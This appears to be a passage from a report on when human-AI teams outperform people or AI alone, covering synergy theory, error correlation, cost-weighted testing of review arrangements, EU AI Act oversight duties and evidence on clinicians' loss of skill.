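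### When combining can beat both parties

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, explain mathematically why a team needs members with different strengths. They divide cases into types, such as sharp and blurry scans. For each type, h is the person's average error, a is the AI's, and w is the weight the team gives to the person, from 0 to 1:

team's error = a + w × (h − a)

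If a team's error on each type of case is a weighted average of the person's error (h) and the AI's error (a), with weight w on the person's, it lies between the two. The team beats the AI overall if w × (h − a), averaged over all cases, is negative. That happens when the person has a lower error than the AI on some types and the team gives the person enough weight on those types.

In their example, doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease, and each error is the distance from the correct grade. There are two equally common types of patient. The doctors' average error is 0.75 and the AI's is 0.50 in both scenarios, and the team uses the same weights:

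| Scenario | Patients | Doctor | AI | Weight on doctor | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| | Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.53 |
| Different strengths | Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The team does worse than the AI in the first scenario and better in the second, although it is equally good at deciding whom to trust, because the doctor has a much larger advantage on type 2 patients in the second scenario. If the team instead put most of the weight on the less accurate party for each type, it could do worse than both the doctor and the AI. With the first scenario's errors, and weights on the doctor of 0.9 for type 1 patients and 0.1 for type 2, its average error would be 0.79.

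Under these assumptions, a team can beat both the person and the AI only if each is better than the other on some type of case, and only if the weight given to the person varies by type. An organisation that finds its AI ahead on every type of case it can identify therefore has little reason to expect a team to outperform the AI alone.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a team that achieves synergy always does worse than the person alone on some types of case. In the second scenario, type 2 patients have an average error of 0.35 with the doctor alone and 0.46 with the team. If the team improved on the person for every type, the AI would have to be better than the person on every type, and then the team could not beat the AI. The types could correspond to groups of patients defined by age, sex or ethnicity, so an organisation should check the error for each group as well as the average.

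The assumption that a team's error lies between the person's and the AI's fits numerical forecasts less well. If a planner forecasts 120 units, an algorithm forecasts 90 and customers buy 105, the average of the two forecasts is exactly right, because one was 15 units too high and the other 15 too low.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the team must outperform always picking the better of the person's and the AI's answers on each case. A team that only chooses between the two answers can never pass this test, but a team that averages forecasts can. These results do not apply to the ordinary definition of synergy, which compares the team's overall score with the person's and the AI's.

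### Why confidence alone is not enough

A team could settle disagreements by averaging the two parties' probabilities or following whoever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will be less accurate than the worse party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases to which either gives a 70% probability turn out positive.

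An invented example shows how this can happen. A radiologist and an AI each estimate the probability of pneumonia in 400 patients:

| Radiologist | AI | Patients | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 200 | 200 |
| 80% | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 40% | 80% | 100 | 40 |

Both are calibrated. Each gives 300 patients an 80% probability of pneumonia, and 240 of them have it. Each gives another 100 patients a 40% probability, and 40 of them have it. If each diagnoses pneumonia whenever the probability is above 50%, each is right about 240 patients with pneumonia and 60 without it, which is 75% of the 400.

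When the person and the AI system disagree, the average of their probabilities is 60%, so a team that uses the average diagnoses pneumonia in all 400 patients. It is right for only 280 of them, or 70%, which is worse than either alone. Following whichever is more confident gives the same result. But most patients on whom the two disagree are healthy, which the team could learn from past records. A team that used this information would be right for 320 patients, or 80%.

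The theorem means that good confidence estimates are not enough to guarantee a gain from teaming, not that teams usually do worse. According to Peng and colleagues, combining judgments can work if the parties are independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI, or if there is data on how their answers relate to each other and to the truth. An organisation should therefore record both judgments for each case, along with what turned out to be true.

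The one exception is that the team can safely follow a calibrated party when it is completely certain. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Confidence of 95% is not enough, because the party may be much less reliable on the cases where the other disagrees.

### When both make the same mistakes

A team can't choose the right answer if neither member has it. If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases, so a team that always chose the better answer would be right 96% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of cases and the maximum falls to 88%.

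Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain correlation, no rule that uses only answers and confidence can beat the better party. They analysed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance.

That supports looking for partners with different weaknesses, but the threshold is not a practical guide. The formula is accurate only for parties who do little better than guessing. For two parties with 80% accuracy, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

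Shared errors also make it harder to benefit from an unfamiliar AI. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study when a person can be sure of doing better with an AI than without it (augmentation, not synergy), despite not knowing exactly how good its predictions are. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, a cautious rule guarantees a gain. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person.

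The researchers compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The errors of the people and the models had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Some of the correlation on future events is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance make the same error whatever happens. Only one of the prompts designed to vary the model's reasoning produced a negative correlation, and only for the social science experiments. In that case, combining the forecasts cut the squared error by about 6% compared with the people's forecasts after statistical correction.

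### Testing the arrangements

These theories identify what to look for but cannot predict how a particular reviewer and model will perform together. An organisation can find out in five steps:

1. Score people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same recent cases, or on randomly assigned groups of cases. Save the AI's answer before anyone sees it.
2. Give each kind of error a cost, and add up the costs for each arrangement.
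3. Add the cost of people's time, including second opinions and discussions.
4. Try other ways of organising the team, such as letting the AI decide only the cases where it has a good record.
5. Repeat the test when the model changes.

The test needs enough cases in which the rare errors that matter most could occur. If severe cases are too scarce, the organisation can add more and then weight the results to reflect how often such cases normally occur. It should also confirm its choice on new cases, since the arrangement that scored best in the first test may have done so by chance.

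A new model can reverse the result of an earlier comparison, even if it is better than the old one. It may no longer make the errors that people used to catch, so that when they overrule it, they only replace right answers with wrong ones. New staff or different kinds of cases can also change the result, so the organisation should keep testing a random sample of its work between model updates.

### A worked example

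Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 cases. It counts an ordinary error, such as an unnecessary follow-up appointment, as 1 unit of harm and a severe error, such as a missed tumour, as 100.

| Arrangement | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 98 | 2 | 298 |
| AI alone | 45 | 5 | 545 |
| Human-AI team | 69 | 1 | 169 |

The AI makes the fewest errors, 50 against the team's 70, but its errors cost more than three times as much. The team saves 376 units over 1,000 cases compared with the AI alone, so it is the better choice as long as human review costs less than 0.376 units per case. If an ordinary error costs $20, that limit is $7.52, or about seven and a half minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If people take just as long without the AI, the team is also better than people alone.

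The clinic doesn't need to agree that a severe error is exactly 100 times as bad as an ordinary one. Before counting people's time, the team is better than the AI as long as a severe error is more than six times as bad, because the team avoids four severe errors and adds 24 ordinary ones.

The number of severe errors is less certain. The whole advantage depends on a difference of five to one, which could easily occur by chance even if the true rates were equal. If the team had made two severe errors and 68 ordinary ones, its cost would be 268 and the limit on review costs would fall to 0.277 per case. Finding 20 severe errors against four in a test with four times as many cases would be much stronger evidence.

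Another arrangement may be better than either. Suppose the AI decides 800 cases and a person reviews the 200 where it is least confident. This produces 50 ordinary errors and two severe ones, which cost 250. The table adds the cost of review at three different prices per case:

| Arrangement | Review costs 0.05 | Review costs 0.20 | Review costs 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 545 | 545 | 545 |
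| Team reviews all 1,000 cases | 219 | 369 | 2,169 |
| Team reviews 200 cases | 260 | 290 | 650 |

A person should review every case when review costs less than about 0.10 units per case. Between about 0.10 and 1.48 units, the person should review only the uncertain cases, and above that the AI should work alone. If the clinic had compared only AI alone with full review, it would have missed that reviewing only the uncertain cases was the best arrangement in the middle range.

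### The case for removing the person

The case for AI alone is strongest when the AI does better on every important type of case and makes severe errors no more often than the team. Having a person make the final decision then costs money and, under the assumptions of Donahue and colleagues, cannot improve average performance. It may make average performance worse, as happened with the deepfake clips and the phone calls. Removing the reviewer can also shorten the wait for a result.

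Regulators have already accepted AI alone for some narrow medical tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient, without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff still take the photographs, and a specialist examines the patients the program refers. Because the program answers one well-defined question, its authorisation is not evidence that an AI could replace a doctor who has to decide what to investigate.

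The main risk is that the test cases don't represent future ones. A detector that is excellent on familiar deepfakes may fail on a new type, and nobody will notice unless someone checks its results. An organisation that removes routine review still needs people to investigate complaints, inspect random samples and stop the system when its performance changes.

### The case for a person's final say

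A person should be able to overrule the AI when they have important information that the AI lacks. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* uses the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases where a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. In the classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema because he goes every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg.

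The same reasoning applies when someone knows that a street festival will raise a shop's sales, or that a video shows a politician supposedly speaking at an event that never took place. Planners at the European retailer did much better than usual when they had such information. A person may also prevent a few severe errors that do as much harm as many ordinary ones, as in the worked example.

People too often think a case is an exception that justifies overriding the AI. In the knee MRI dataset, doctors who kept their answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. An organisation can ask for a specific reason before accepting an override, preferably a fact that the AI did not have, and then check which kinds of reason lead to better results. This resembles the exception in the no-free-lunch theorem, where one party stays in charge and the other corrects only clear mistakes.

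Giving a person the final say is the sensible default when nobody has tested the AI on the organisation's own cases. The organisation can then compare the AI's saved answers with people's decisions and give the AI a larger role if the results justify it.

### The case for dividing the work

Dividing cases between people and AI lets an organisation use people where they help without asking them to judge every piece of the AI's advice. This division accounted for nearly all of the team's gain in the fact-checking experiment. It also saves time, so it does better than full review in the worked example once people's time becomes moderately expensive. Some medical products already work this way. Oxipit's ChestLink, certified in Europe in 2022, reports on chest X-rays that it classes as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

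Dividing cases between a person and an AI system works only if something known in advance predicts which will do better. The AI's confidence is the usual choice, but it was a poor guide to GPT-5-mini's errors and to the fake political videos. Other features may then work better, such as whether a product is new or a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine.

Once people get only the difficult cases, they may take more care, or they may become tired and lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. The gain can also shrink as AI improves, as it did in the fact-checking study.

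### Accountability and the duty of human oversight

Someone has to answer for a harmful decision, and a team can make it unclear who. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, note that individual contributions become hard to trace when a decision emerges from a complex exchange between people and AI. Recording each party's independent answer and the reason for the final one makes them easier to trace. Dividing the cases also helps, because the record shows who decided each one. A doctor who has ten seconds to approve each AI report may be held responsible for decisions without having much real control over them.

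In some fields, the law limits the choice. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

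The developer must also enable the people overseeing the system to understand its abilities and limits and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically. These duties do not require a person to approve every output, so they allow an AI to decide some cases under supervision. The duties refer to overreliance but not underreliance, although people in many of the experiments lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones.

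The duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. This is the likely date for most diagnostic software, which the EU regulates as a medical device.

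By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so it is still unclear how regulators will decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has appointed and trained a supervisor. But the hospital has to compare the team with the AI alone to find out whether the supervisor catches dangerous errors without overruling too many right answers.

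### Loss of skill

A person can correct an AI or take over from it only if they can still do the job. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues published evidence that this ability may fade. They studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious areas.

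The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in the kinds of patients or a seasonal difference could explain some of the fall.

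A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They recorded how often doctors found at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
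|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, neither inexperienced nor experienced doctors' results differed significantly from their results before they used it. The apparent lasting gain for inexperienced doctors almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, however, since the interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five points. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, interprets the evidence as reassuring.

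The Polish result therefore suggests a possible loss of skill but does not establish one. That possibility matters most for organisations that rely on people to catch rare errors. In the worked example, just one more severe error caused by lost skill would remove about a quarter of the team's advantage over AI alone. Dividing the work carries a related risk, because trainees may never practise on the easy cases that the AI handles.

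A clinic can reduce the risk of doctors losing skill by having every doctor handle some randomly chosen cases without AI. Those cases keep doctors in practice and reveal any decline early. They also show how well doctors perform alone, which the clinic needs to know each time it repeats the test.
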